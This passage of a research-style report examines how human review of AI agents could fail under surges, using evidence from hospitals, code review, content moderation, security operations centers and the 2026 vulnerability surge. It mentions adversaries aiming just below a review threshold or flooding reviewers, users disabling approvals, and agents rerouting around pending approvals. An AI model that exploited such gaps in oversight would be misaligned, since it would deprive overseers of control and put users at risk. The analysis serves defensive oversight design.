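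The model also leaves out adversaries. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that an attacker who learns which cases get little scrutiny can aim just below the threshold, and they suggest checking some low-risk cases at random.

### How people work under load

Hospitals have better data on the effects of surges than AI companies do. *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety* (Kc and Terwiesch, 2009) studied two groups at a large US teaching hospital. One was the staff who move patients around the building, with about 17,000 recorded trips. The other was a heart and chest surgery unit that treated 2,740 patients between 2003 and 2006. For both, the study separated current load from overwork, meaning how far load had recently exceeded its usual level. It controlled for each trip's route and equipment and for each surgical patient's medical risks.

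Staff worked faster when they were busy. When load rose by 20%, transporters finished a trip about 3% sooner. In the surgery unit, when load was 10% higher, stays were about 20% shorter, a reduction of more than two days. Overwork had the opposite effect. Transporters slowed down after four busy hours, and surgical patients stayed about six hours longer after a week in which load was one percentage point above average.

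Kc and Terwiesch also report that a 10% increase in overwork was associated with a 2.2% increase in deaths in the hospital. By their formula this means 2.2 percentage points, a large increase against an average death rate of 6.8%. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 7% to 90% higher odds of death. Current load had no significant direct effect on deaths, but it did lead to earlier discharges, which were associated with a very small increase in deaths after patients had gone home. The study is observational and covers one hospital, so something other than overwork may have made those weeks dangerous.

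If reviewers behave the same way, the flow calculation underestimates the recovery time. Suppose the 12 reviewers work a fifth faster during the eight-hour spike and a tenth slower afterwards. The backlog peaks at about 750 cases instead of 864, but the tired team can then decide fewer than 65 cases an hour and takes six and a half days to catch up instead of three. If the team slowed by a sixth after the spike, it would never catch up. These percentages are invented, and the transporters' were much smaller, but even a small slowdown can eliminate the surplus of a team that has little to begin with.

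There may also be a limit to how much people can speed up. *Past the Point of Speeding Up*, a later hospital study, found an N-shaped relationship between occupancy and length of stay. As wards fill up, stays get longer, then shorter as staff speed up, then longer again once staff can no longer compensate by working harder.

Some newer experiments look at people reviewing an AI system's output. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate shown. The experts had a ten-second countdown for half the images in each round.

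The experts abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong AI one equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 cases (about 7%) each time. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, though this comparison rests on only 38 cases. Their overall reliance on the AI, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting its answer), rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists' time pressure usually comes from a large caseload rather than a clock, and that earlier studies disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation.

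The AI system's advice reduced the experts' average error, and the countdown did less damage when they had the advice than when they worked alone. A summary from an AI model could likewise help a hurried reviewer in most cases but make some of the worst mistakes worse.

Effort seems to matter as well as time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions and corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work. In many review tools, closing a flag as a false alarm probably takes one click, while escalating it requires a written explanation. During a surge, that difference in effort would affect reviewers' decisions more than usual.

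### A step in code review

Software companies have already faced something like the step described above, because AI tools let developers write code faster than colleagues can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. By the end of the study period, AI tools were writing about 90% of merged pull requests, a share that rose fastest after the release of Claude Opus 4.5.

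Each reviewer began handling about twice as many pull requests, and the changes grew larger. Human reviewers increasingly approved pull requests without comment, and within months automated review had wider coverage than human review. This is close to what the model of selective checking would predict.

Yet the share of changes the company reversed did not rise, and neither did fixes after merging. Perhaps much of the earlier commenting had done little to prevent faults, the automated reviewers made up for what people no longer did, or the faults hadn't surfaced yet. Code review offers limited guidance for AI oversight, since nobody at the company was trying to hide harmful code from reviewers, and reversals would be a poor measure if somebody had been.

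*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses a larger dataset, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that it came from who was submitting the code. Human comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of change, including those with no trace of AI. Reviewers who are short of time may be putting less effort into all their reviews, although the figure would also fall if changes got longer and reviewers made as many comments as before.

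In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers say that large and frequent AI-written changes strain their attention and lead to shallow or missed reviews. They also say that the people submitting code sometimes can't answer questions about what an AI tool wrote for them, so the reviewer has to work out what the code was for. Reviewers then have more changes to review, and each takes longer. A person reviewing an agent's session has the same difficulty, since there may be no one to ask except the agent.

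Review can also stop entirely, as when tired Codex users turn approvals off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had switched on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval causes damage. But they do illustrate that an empty queue is weak evidence that review is keeping up, because automatic approval also empties the queue.

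### When overload outlasts its cause

In the flow calculation, a backlog starts to shrink as soon as arrivals return to normal. But in some computer systems, a temporary shock causes an overload, and the overload creates extra work that keeps the system overloaded after the shock has passed. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*.

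*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) explains how a system becomes vulnerable. Suppose a database can answer 300 requests a second, and engineers put a cache in front of it that answers 90% of requests from memory. The service can now take 3,000 requests a second, but if the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times what it can handle. Operators accept such risks every day because running with enough spare capacity to be safe would cost much more.

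Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 failures of this kind, including four each at Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. Load spikes were among the triggers in about 35% of them. In more than half, retries kept the failure going because programs that got no answer sent their requests again, adding to the load that had delayed the answer. Outages lasted from 1.5 to more than 73 hours, most commonly between four and ten. In over 55% of cases, engineers recovered by shedding load, for example by dropping or slowing requests.

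Returning to normal load may not be enough to clear a backlog. During a load test at Twitter, a service began to fail, and operators cut its traffic to more than 20% below the pre-test level. The queue was still over 50% longer than before the test, and the share of successful requests kept falling. The long queue was filling up memory, so the program spent more time clearing it, which slowed down the jobs in the queue. The failure continued until the service was restarted.

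Brooker (2021), an engineer, wrote in a blog post that he thought the Bronson paper overstated its novelty, because people in health care and operations research already knew the problem well. Retries also happen in human queues. A hurried reviewer makes a wrong decision, and the case comes back as rework or an appeal. Someone who hears nothing reports the same problem again. An agent that waits too long for approval may try another route, which sets off another flag.

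It takes little for this to happen to the example team. Suppose 5% of decisions normally come back for another ten minutes of work. Twelve reviewers make 72 decisions an hour and settle about 68 cases for good, which is enough to keep up with 60 new ones. If they hurry whenever there is a backlog, and 20% of those hurried decisions come back, they settle fewer than 58 cases an hour. The eight-hour spike then leaves a backlog of about 980, which keeps growing by two or three cases an hour after arrivals return to 60 an hour. The team can no longer catch up, even though it has as many reviewers and receives as many new cases as before the spike.

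Fifteen reviewers with the same habits would settle 72 cases an hour and recover in three days. The team of 12 would recover only if fewer cases than usual arrived. If the company halved arrivals to 30 an hour, the team would catch up in about a day and a half and could then return to careful work at 60 an hour. Slack that looks generous on a calm day may therefore determine whether a team recovers without outside help.

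Bartolucci and Vivo's model can also have more than one solution at the same arrival rate, including a relatively calm state and a more congested one in which reviewers check much less. They report the calm one and leave open how a team might move between them. They mention that delays can reduce demand, for instance when customers go elsewhere. A long wait for approval might similarly lead users to run fewer agents, which would help the team recover.

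Restarting a computer service clears its queue with little harm, since users can send their requests again. But a review team that discarded its backlog would lose flagged cases, which might be what an attacker who caused the surge wanted.

We don't know how often human review gets stuck in this way. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers commented less, but work did not come back more often. The loop also depends on which mistakes reviewers make when they hurry. Users appeal when a reviewer wrongly blocks something, but hardly anyone complains about a harmful action that a reviewer let through. A team that copes by approving more will therefore get fewer cases back and clear its queue sooner, but its mistakes may stay hidden until someone re-examines old approvals or the harm becomes visible.

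## What happened when content moderation lost reviewers or was flooded

In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter sent home the moderators who decide whether posts and videos break their rules. The three companies relied on tens of thousands of moderators, according to Michigan Public's *Facebook, YouTube Warn Of More Mistakes As Machines Replace Moderators* (2020), and many worked for outside contractors. Software took over much of the work just as people began spending more time online, so the companies had more to review and fewer people to review it. All three published figures for the months before and after, making this the closest thing to an experiment on what happens when a large review operation loses its people.

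The moderators still knew how to do the job, but for privacy and security reasons they could not do some of it outside the office. Facebook moved the most sensitive work, such as reports of suicide and child exploitation, to full-time employees. Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that by mid-May a majority of its contractors could review from home (Facebook, 2020). Bringing back a reserve of trained people therefore took up to two months, largely because of limits on where they could work. An AI company whose transcripts contain customers' data or security secrets could have the same problem.

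### YouTube removed more

At YouTube, software normally flags a video and a person decides whether to remove it. Every quarter, reviewers clear millions of flagged videos as harmless. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the choice the company faced when it lost most of this human review. It could limit removals to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos up. Or it could let software remove videos without human review, which would also take down some harmless ones.

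YouTube chose the second option and removed 11.4 million videos between April and June, up from 6.1 million in the previous quarter (Tubefilter, 2020). Removals more than tripled in violent extremism and child safety, where YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy. They included videos of dares and challenges that the software wrongly flagged as dangerous to children.

YouTube tried to limit the damage to people who had done nothing wrong. It stopped issuing strikes, which are penalties against a channel, for videos removed without human review unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. It also expected more appeals and put extra resources into reviewing them. Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and reinstated videos rose from about 41,000 to 161,000, which raised the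 share of successful appeals from 25% to 50%.

Uploaders appealed about 2.7% of removals in the first quarter and 2.9% in the second, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the second. A manager who tracked only the number of appeals per removal would have seen almost no sign of a change in accuracy. The 50% success rate is not a reliable estimate for the other 97% of removals, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. But if even a tenth of those uncontested removals were wrong, about 1.1 million harmless videos stayed offline.

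### Facebook's results depended on the kind of content

Facebook also relied more on software, but removals did not rise in every category. The table shows how many millions of pieces of content Facebook and Instagram (which Facebook owns) took action on in 2020. Action usually means removal, but it can also mean adding a warning screen.

| | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
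| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 | 22.5 | 22.1 |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 | 9.5 | 12.4 |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 | 15.1 | 19.2 |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 | 0.48 | 1.0 |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 | 0.28 | 1.3 |

Hate speech removals more than doubled after Facebook extended its detection software to more languages. Removals of self-injury content fell, as did removals of child exploitation content on Instagram. Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, attributes these falls to the shortage of reviewers, since the company relies heavily on people in these areas (Rosen 2020, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*). The Instagram figures recovered in the third quarter, though review capacity was still below normal (Rosen 2020, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*).

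Facebook had prioritized these same categories for review. It could send its remaining reviewers to the most dangerous content, but software handled that content worst, so removals fell anyway. Rosen maintains that the company still acted on the most harmful material within each category, but published no figures that would let outsiders check.

Removal counts are an imperfect measure because they also depend on how much harmful content people post and how well software finds it. On Facebook, action on suicide and self-injury content fell from 1.7 million pieces to 911,000 in the second quarter, but Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) reports that the figure was 5 million at the end of 2019. Most of that decline came before the moderators had been away for long. Instagram's sharp fall and quick recovery are better evidence that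 reviewers mattered.

Twitter's enforcement also fell in most of these areas. In the first half of 2020, it acted against 34% fewer accounts for abuse than in the previous half-year, 35% fewer for hateful conduct and 49% fewer for promoting suicide or self-harm. Action against child sexual exploitation rose by 68%, and Twitter had enlarged the teams working on it. Twitter also promised not to let software permanently suspend any account without human review. Enforcement against hateful conduct and abuse rebounded strongly later in the year, but Twitter attributed this to policy changes, so the earlier drop is hard to explain by staffing alone.

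### Appeals that nobody heard

Facebook users appealed 2.3 million removals for adult nudity in the first quarter of 2020 and 12,600 in the second, according to Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020). Facebook took action on almost as much nudity in the second quarter as in the first, 35.7 million pieces compared with 39.5 million. A POLITICO article, reposted by the Hungarian government (2020), mistakenly described the appeals as successful ones, when the figures count all appeals filed. Either way, the drop could be mistaken for a large improvement in accuracy.

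Appeals fell because Facebook had largely stopped offering them. Users could still say that they disagreed with a decision, but WITNESS's *As content moderators go home content could go down* (2020) quotes a March notice in which the company warned that "we likely won't review content a second time." In May, Zuckerberg explained that Facebook was now prioritizing first reviews of severe reports over second reviews of other content.

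First-quarter figures give a rough estimate of how many mistakes went uncorrected in the second quarter. ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, counted just over 600,000 nudity posts that Facebook restored in the first quarter. If users had appealed and Facebook had restored posts at the same rates in the second, there would have been about two million appeals and 540,000 restorations. The true number of mistakes was probably higher because software was making more of the decisions.

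Instagram recorded no appeals in the second quarter. EFF, a digital rights group, compared the first two quarters for posts removed as child nudity or exploitation. Instagram restored 16,200 of these posts after appeals in the first quarter and 10 in the second. Removals fell only by half, so at the first-quarter rate Instagram would have restored about 8,000.

A company can also correct mistakes without an appeal. In the second quarter, Facebook restored 533,000 posts this way that it had removed as terrorist content, and another 135,000 that it had removed as organized hate. It did not explain how it found them. This probably works best when one faulty rule has caused thousands of identical mistakes, and worst for a single post that software misread, whose owner knew it was harmless but had no way to get a person to look at it.

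Facebook also stopped the random sampling it used to measure prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Reviewers have to label each sample by hand, and Facebook wanted them to remove harmful posts instead. As a result, it could not calculate the prevalence of violent content or adult nudity for the second quarter. Appeals and samples were two of Facebook's best ways to find out how often its software was wrong, and it had fewer of both during the months when it relied on that software most.

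### What each company protected

YouTube put viewers' interests ahead of uploaders', but kept a way for uploaders to get their videos back. Facebook kept its remaining reviewers on the most serious reports and gave up much of its ability to correct or even count its mistakes. Facebook's choice is easy to defend case by case, because an hour spent on suicide reports plausibly does more good than an hour spent on disputed nudity.

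Software that removes more content on weaker evidence makes more mistakes, so companies that expand automatic removal also need to expand appeals. YouTube expanded both. Facebook relied on software while cutting back appeals, and this hurt some users badly. POLITICO reported that scores of accounts belonging to Syrian activists documenting possible war crimes were closed overnight, often with no right of appeal. But neither company disclosed how many reviewers it had left, so YouTube may simply have had more people to spare.

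Five years later, in January 2025, Facebook's parent company, Meta, began taking steps to allow more speech and make fewer enforcement mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that by mid-2025 the company had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, while the prevalence of rule-breaking content stayed fairly steady in most areas. These are Meta's own figures, and the company wasn't facing a surge at the time. But they suggest that many wrongful removals had protected hardly anyone, which weakens the argument for removing content more broadly whenever reviewers are scarce.

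### The lost training data

Moderators' decisions on flagged posts also become labelled examples for training the classifier, the program that sorts harmful posts from harmless ones. When moderators make fewer decisions, the classifier has less to learn from while posts keep changing. Users who promote eating disorders, for instance, respond to a banned hashtag by inventing a new spelling of it. Gerrard (2020), in *The COVID-19 Mental Health Content Moderation Conundrum*, worried that this vocabulary would have changed by the time moderators came back, so their knowledge would be out of date as well.

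In February 2021, Varun Reddy, a policy manager at Facebook, acknowledged that the drop in human review had changed "how effective the AI is over time" (Quartz, 2021). Nearly a year after the moderators went home, he was still only hopeful that the AI systems would return to full strength in the coming weeks and months.

How much training the software lost is unknown, and Facebook's published figures seem to show that it improved. The share of removed hate speech that software found before any user reported it rose from 89% to 95% in the second quarter of 2020, and from 45% to 84% on Instagram. Some of the improvement was real, since the software now covered more languages. But the share also rises if reviewers get through fewer user reports, even when the software has not improved. No published data separate the two effects.

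For an AI company, the damage from a surge could outlast the backlog. A monitor tuned on reviewers' verdicts would have fewer verdicts to train on, or hurried ones, just when a new model was behaving in ways the monitor's earlier training data didn't cover.

### The Christchurch videos

In March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the killings live on Facebook. Other people re-uploaded the video across the internet. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours. According to Stanford Law School's *Why The New Zealand Shooting Video Keeps Circulating*, Facebook's software blocked 1.2 million of them at upload. The other 300,000 or so reached the site before Facebook removed them.

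At YouTube, copies arrived as fast as one a second, or 3,600 an hour, which is 60 times the example team's arrival rate. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 600 reviewers, but a person can recognize a copy of a known video much faster than that. At ten seconds each, ten reviewers could almost keep pace with the peak.

A flagged video could stay up and spread until a reviewer made a decision. YouTube's team worked through the night but kept falling behind. Engadget's *A New Zealand shooting video hit YouTube every second this weekend* (2019) describes how the company then suspended human review and let software remove whatever it flagged. YouTube also disabled several search functions, including sorting by upload date, and directed searches for the attack towards established news outlets. These search changes made the remaining copies harder to find. Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product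 officer, acknowledged that the software also deleted harmless videos.

YouTube's detection software was weakest at the start, when it was needed most. The footage was filmed from the attacker's point of view, and Mohan told NPR in an interview carried by WPSU (2019) that the algorithms had to learn to recognize it "literally on the fly", without the usual training examples. The Independent reported that many uploaders altered their copies, which got past the detection systems. The software also had to avoid removing legitimate news coverage.

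Once Facebook had identified a version of the video, it added that version to a database and could block further copies automatically, so one decision settled thousands of cases. A team reviewing AI agents could save time the same way when fifty sessions contain the same odd command. But agents' sessions are usually less alike than copies of a video, and the same command can be harmless in one session and part of an attack in another.

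The episode shows why the emergency rule matters when an adversary wants to exhaust reviewers, although these uploaders wanted people to see the video and weren't particularly trying to exhaust YouTube's moderators. YouTube switched to removing videos without review, so uploading more copies gained the uploaders nothing further. If it had switched to leaving unreviewed videos up, anyone could have defeated moderation by uploading enough copies.

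### What carries over to AI oversight

Automatic decisions postpone some human work, because people have to deal with the appeals. If six of the example team's 12 reviewers are suddenly absent, the other six can decide 36 of the 60 cases that arrive each hour. If software blocks the remaining 24 and users appeal against 3% of the blocks, roughly the rate at YouTube, the appeals add less than one case an hour.

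Someone whose agent has stopped halfway through a job has more reason to appeal than the uploader of an old video. Suppose users appeal half of all blocks, and each appeal takes ten minutes to review. If reviewers hear appeals immediately, they have less time for new cases, so software blocks more of those, which leads to more appeals. This levels off at 48 blocks and 24 appeals an hour, which leaves reviewers time for only 12 first reviews an hour, even with half the team still at work.

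The company could postpone the appeals instead. The six reviewers would then make 36 first reviews an hour while 12 appeals an hour piled up. After 30 days, 8,640 appeals would be waiting, and the full team, once back, would need another 30 days to clear them. Refusing to hear appeals at all, as Facebook mostly did, eliminates this work, but the company then never learns which blocks were mistakes.

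AI oversight could also run short of people with particular skills, as content moderation did. Brookings' *COVID-19 is triggering a massive experiment in algorithmic content moderation* describes how platforms prioritized some regions when assigning their few remaining reviewers, while software worked less well in less widely spoken languages because it had less text to learn from. The places that lost human review could therefore be those where software was the weakest substitute. In AI oversight, the scarce people may be security specialists, or researchers who can follow what a new model is doing in an unfamiliar field. An automated reviewer has probably seen few examples of that work too.

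In content moderation, users can report what the software misses, which matters most where the software is poor. In the second quarter of 2020, Facebook's software found only 13.3% of the bullying content the company acted on, and users reported the rest. With most AI agents, nobody outside the company running them sees the transcripts. If a monitor misses something in an internal training run, or a tired reviewer dismisses the flag, there may be no one else to report the problem until the harm becomes visible.

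The biggest difference between content moderation and agent oversight is how easily mistakes can be undone. A platform can restore a video it removed wrongly, usually with little lost besides time, but nobody can recall a password that an agent has sent to an outside server. Some moderation mistakes can't be undone either, such as letting people view a massacre video or missing a suicidal post. In both fields, wrongly stopping something is usually easier to repair than wrongly allowing it. YouTube's 2020 choice therefore suits dangerous agent actions better than it suited ordinary videos, as long as someone reviews the appeals.

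Blocking can cause its own problems in AI oversight, because tired users of coding agents can switch off approvals, whereas uploaders can't turn off YouTube's moderation. Some blocks are also hard to undo. PPC Land's *YouTube CEO defends AI moderation as creators lose channels overnight* covers creators' protests about software closing entire channels, and a channel may be someone's livelihood. Similarly, stopping an agent halfway through moving a database can leave the database in a worse state than if the agent had finished or never started.

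The 2020 figures are a poor guide to the accuracy of automated review today. Classifiers then often missed context, which current language models interpret far better, so a company that lost half its reviewers now would have a stronger fallback than Facebook had. It would still need people to check the automated review, and Facebook took reviewers off that work in 2020 when it was short of them.

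## What happened when security teams were flooded with alerts and vulnerability reports

Security analysts do work that is closer to AI oversight than content moderation is. They search records of what programs and people did inside an organization's network for the few that point to an attack. Large organizations usually gather these analysts in a security operations center, or SOC. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical SOC, in which software raises alerts, tier 1 analysts take a first look, and tier 2 analysts investigate whatever tier 1 can't settle. Tier 2 analysts can also act, for instance by blocking traffic or deactivating an account.

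Security operations centers (SOCs) have had too many alerts for years, most of them harmless. In 2026 security teams also faced a sudden rise in reports of real software flaws, because AI had made flaws easy to find. Both problems produce long queues, but they need different remedies.

### What the alerts turned out to be

The best measurement comes from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, which has thousands of servers, more than 17,000 users and a nine-person SOC. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared the 115.6 million alerts that the center's network monitor raised between April 2018 and July 2022 with the SOC's reports of successful attacks. With help from two of the center's analysts, they also worked out what caused the 14.4 million alerts raised from December 2020 onward.

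| Cause of the alert | Number of alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Legitimate activity that matched a rule | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

Even 0.01% makes successful attacks look more common than they were, because one break-in, through a badly configured database, set off 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. The other two successful attacks in those 20 months set off the other 13.

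From 2020 the center blocked some traffic automatically, which handled 45% of the alerts and left about 13,800 a day. If each took ten minutes to review, the work would occupy 96 people 24 hours a day. A SOC of nine people must have dismissed most of these alerts in bulk or never opened them.

Many of the harmless alerts came from the center's own activities. Outside testers it had engaged to probe its defenses set off 2.7 million, and another 2.6 million were mostly about faults in the monitor's own logging. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the automatic blocking. Better records would have eliminated many of these alerts without extra staff. Alerts had already fallen from about 135,000 a day before September 2020 to 25,000 a day afterwards. Better rules probably explain part of the fall, but the earlier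 period also included an unusual wave of scanning by a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

Real attacks took people a long time to deal with. In the reports that named the analysts involved, 65% of attacks needed two or more. Investigations since 2016 lasted 53 days on average. In the database break-in, the attacker got in at 3:42 one morning and the first alert followed two minutes later, but nobody blocked the machine until 7:11. Over 20 years of reports, more attacks began outside working hours than during them, but the SOC discovered most attacks during the working day, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m. It was staffed around the clock, with fewer people at night. An extra analyst would probably have helped this SOC more at 4 a.m. than at noon.

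Extra analysts could not have helped with every attack, because four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 set off no relevant network alert. The SOC learned of those four from users or through other channels.

The load also varied a great deal. Alerts jumped in early 2022, for example, when attackers and hired testers were scanning for a newly discovered flaw in Log4j, a widely used software package. Yang and colleagues say such swings make staffing hard to plan. Attackers sometimes set off extra alerts deliberately to hide other activity.

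These figures come from one SOC on an unusually open research network, and they leave out alerts from individual computers. A bank's figures would look different. But AI companies should probably expect the same broad pattern from their monitors, since serious incidents are rare and agents do many odd things for good reasons.

### What analysts say about false alarms

Studies of analysts at first seem to contradict each other. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners, 12 of whom agreed that the number of alerts was overwhelming, and interviewed 21 at seven SOCs. Yet 15 of the 18 analysts and managers whom Kokulu and colleagues interviewed said false positives were not a major problem.

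Much of the disagreement is about the meaning of "false positive". The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate, and Alahmadi and colleagues found that most such alarms are what analysts call benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects what its rule describes but the activity has a legitimate explanation. One SOC had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, which is also the name of a database command that attackers use. Every sale set off an alarm, and the analysts could not turn the rule off because it also caught real attacks. An analyst might not call this a false positive, but still has to look at it.

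Analysts could settle many of these cases quickly with context, but they often lack it. At one SOC, they spent time on a flood of strange traffic that came from a new security tool. Nobody had told them about the tool, and even the networking team at the next desks did not know about it. Most of the analysts Kokulu and colleagues interviewed complained that they could not see the whole network. A reviewer of AI transcripts would have the same trouble if they did not know what the user asked for or which tests the company was running that day.

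Organizations can tune their rules to produce fewer alerts, but one manager warned that eliminating every false positive would mean missing some real attacks. Another said that only a lack of staff kept the SOC's response speed from a top rating. A third reported that the team was quick with familiar attacks but struggled to make sense of new kinds. Spare analysts may therefore be little help after a capability jump if it produces cases that nobody on the team has seen before.

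Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, found that analysts often identified true threats correctly but struggled to justify their decisions with accurate evidence. This could slow the response to a surge, since a colleague who takes over a case without a usable explanation has to start again.

Surveys from security companies give more dramatic figures. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* reports that Vectra, which sells detection tools, surveyed hundreds of practitioners and found widespread complaints about false alarms. Security Magazine summarizes a 2022 survey in which 62% of respondents said alert fatigue had contributed to staff turnover. Surveys like these are weak evidence because the companies that pay for them often sell the remedy, respondents may define false alarms differently, and reports of feeling overwhelmed don't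 show how many attacks anyone missed.

Some of the numbers are also hard to believe. Bitdefender's *Every Hour SOCs Run 15 Minutes Are Wasted on False Positives* reports that false positives waste a quarter of each analyst's time, and 286 to 424 hours a week at a typical organization. Together these figures imply a team of 29 to 42 full-time analysts, but Yang and colleagues cite an industry survey in which teams of two to ten were among the most common.

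### The alert that Target ignored

In late 2013, thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a Senate Commerce Committee staff report, reconstructs the theft from press reports and expert analyses. The thieves entered Target's network on November 12, apparently with a refrigeration contractor's login details. On November 30 they installed software to send card data out of the network, and they updated it twice around midnight on December 2. Target's detection software reportedly raised urgent alerts each time, but its security staff did not act on them. Target learned of the theft from the Department of Justice on December 12.

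Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan, testified the following March that the company's systems logged more than a billion activities a day (Senate Commerce Committee, *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches*, hearing transcript, 2015). Software narrowed these to a few hundred for the SOC, where analysts opened dozens of cases. Mulligan said the company believed that some of the intruders' activity had reached the SOC and that analysts had evaluated it.

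A shortage of people is possible but seems unlikely to be the main explanation. At ten minutes each, 300 events a day would occupy about two analysts on duty around the clock. Target did not tell the committee how many analysts it had, and the first of these alerts came on the Saturday after Thanksgiving, when the SOC may have been thinly staffed. But more alerts followed days later, and even a small team could have returned to them in the nearly two weeks between the first alert and the Department of Justice's call.

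Ranking had partly worked, since the software picked the right event out of a billion and showed it to a person. But the alert reportedly carried the generic name "malware.binary", which gave that person little reason to single it out. The committee's staff suggest that analysts might have taken it for a false positive if the system often raised alarms.

Alahmadi and colleagues report that a SOC in Bangalore noticed the alarm and escalated it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The detection software could have deleted the malicious files itself, but Target's security staff had turned that function off. Most SOCs avoid such automatic actions because a false alarm could interrupt the business.

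The evidence points to a vague alert and a failed handoff more than to a lack of analysts. Extra analysts in Bangalore would have escalated the same alert to the same office in Minneapolis. Spare time in Minneapolis might have helped if someone had used it to take a second look, but a rule requiring staff to act on an urgent alert or record a reason for dismissing it would have cost less. As with the OpenAI run that continued for 2.5 hours after a person had begun to review it, the warning at Target reached a person long before anyone stopped the activity.

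### The surge of 2026

Publicly disclosed software flaws usually get a number in a catalog called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 records for 2026 by November 13. Another counter, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 vulnerability disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, according to *Google: Vulnerability Disclosures Double to 10,000 per Month* (Greig, 2026). The pace then seems to have increased. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, shows 57,883 records for the first eight months. If its count is comparable with the other two, around 40,000 more appeared in the next eleven weeks, a daily rate more than twice the earlier one. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, had forecast 66,000 for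 the full year. The count passed that number in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning*, so an organization that had staffed for the forecast would have been short of people for the last quarter.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the volume to people searching for flaws with AI. VulnCheck credits only 442 of the records, about 0.5%, to Anthropic, whose Glasswing program uses AI to look for flaws, so many other researchers and companies must be doing the same. Part of the growth comes from the fact that more organizations are now allowed to issue CVE numbers, but that probably can't account for a doubling between January and August.

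Many of the new records describe flaws that hardly anyone will exploit, but the number of dangerous ones has also risen. VulnCheck finds that attackers consistently exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws. If that share holds, the 2025 records include about 670 exploited flaws, and the 2026 records already include about 1,400. Google's narrower count also rose, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026.

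After a flaw is found, someone has to confirm that it is real, write a fix, check that the fix doesn't break anything else and release it. Everyone who uses the software then has to install the fix. Large companies have sped up some of this work. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, October 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws that month than in any earlier full year, and that the company credits language models for the volume. Its customers then had more than 1,400 fixes to deal with.

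VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026). About 4% were therefore marked as fixed. That figure may be too pessimistic, because some reports were probably recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws that the ledger did not yet show. Still, small teams and volunteers maintain much open-source software, and they got no extra time to handle the reports. Some projects have closed their channels for outside reports of flaws.

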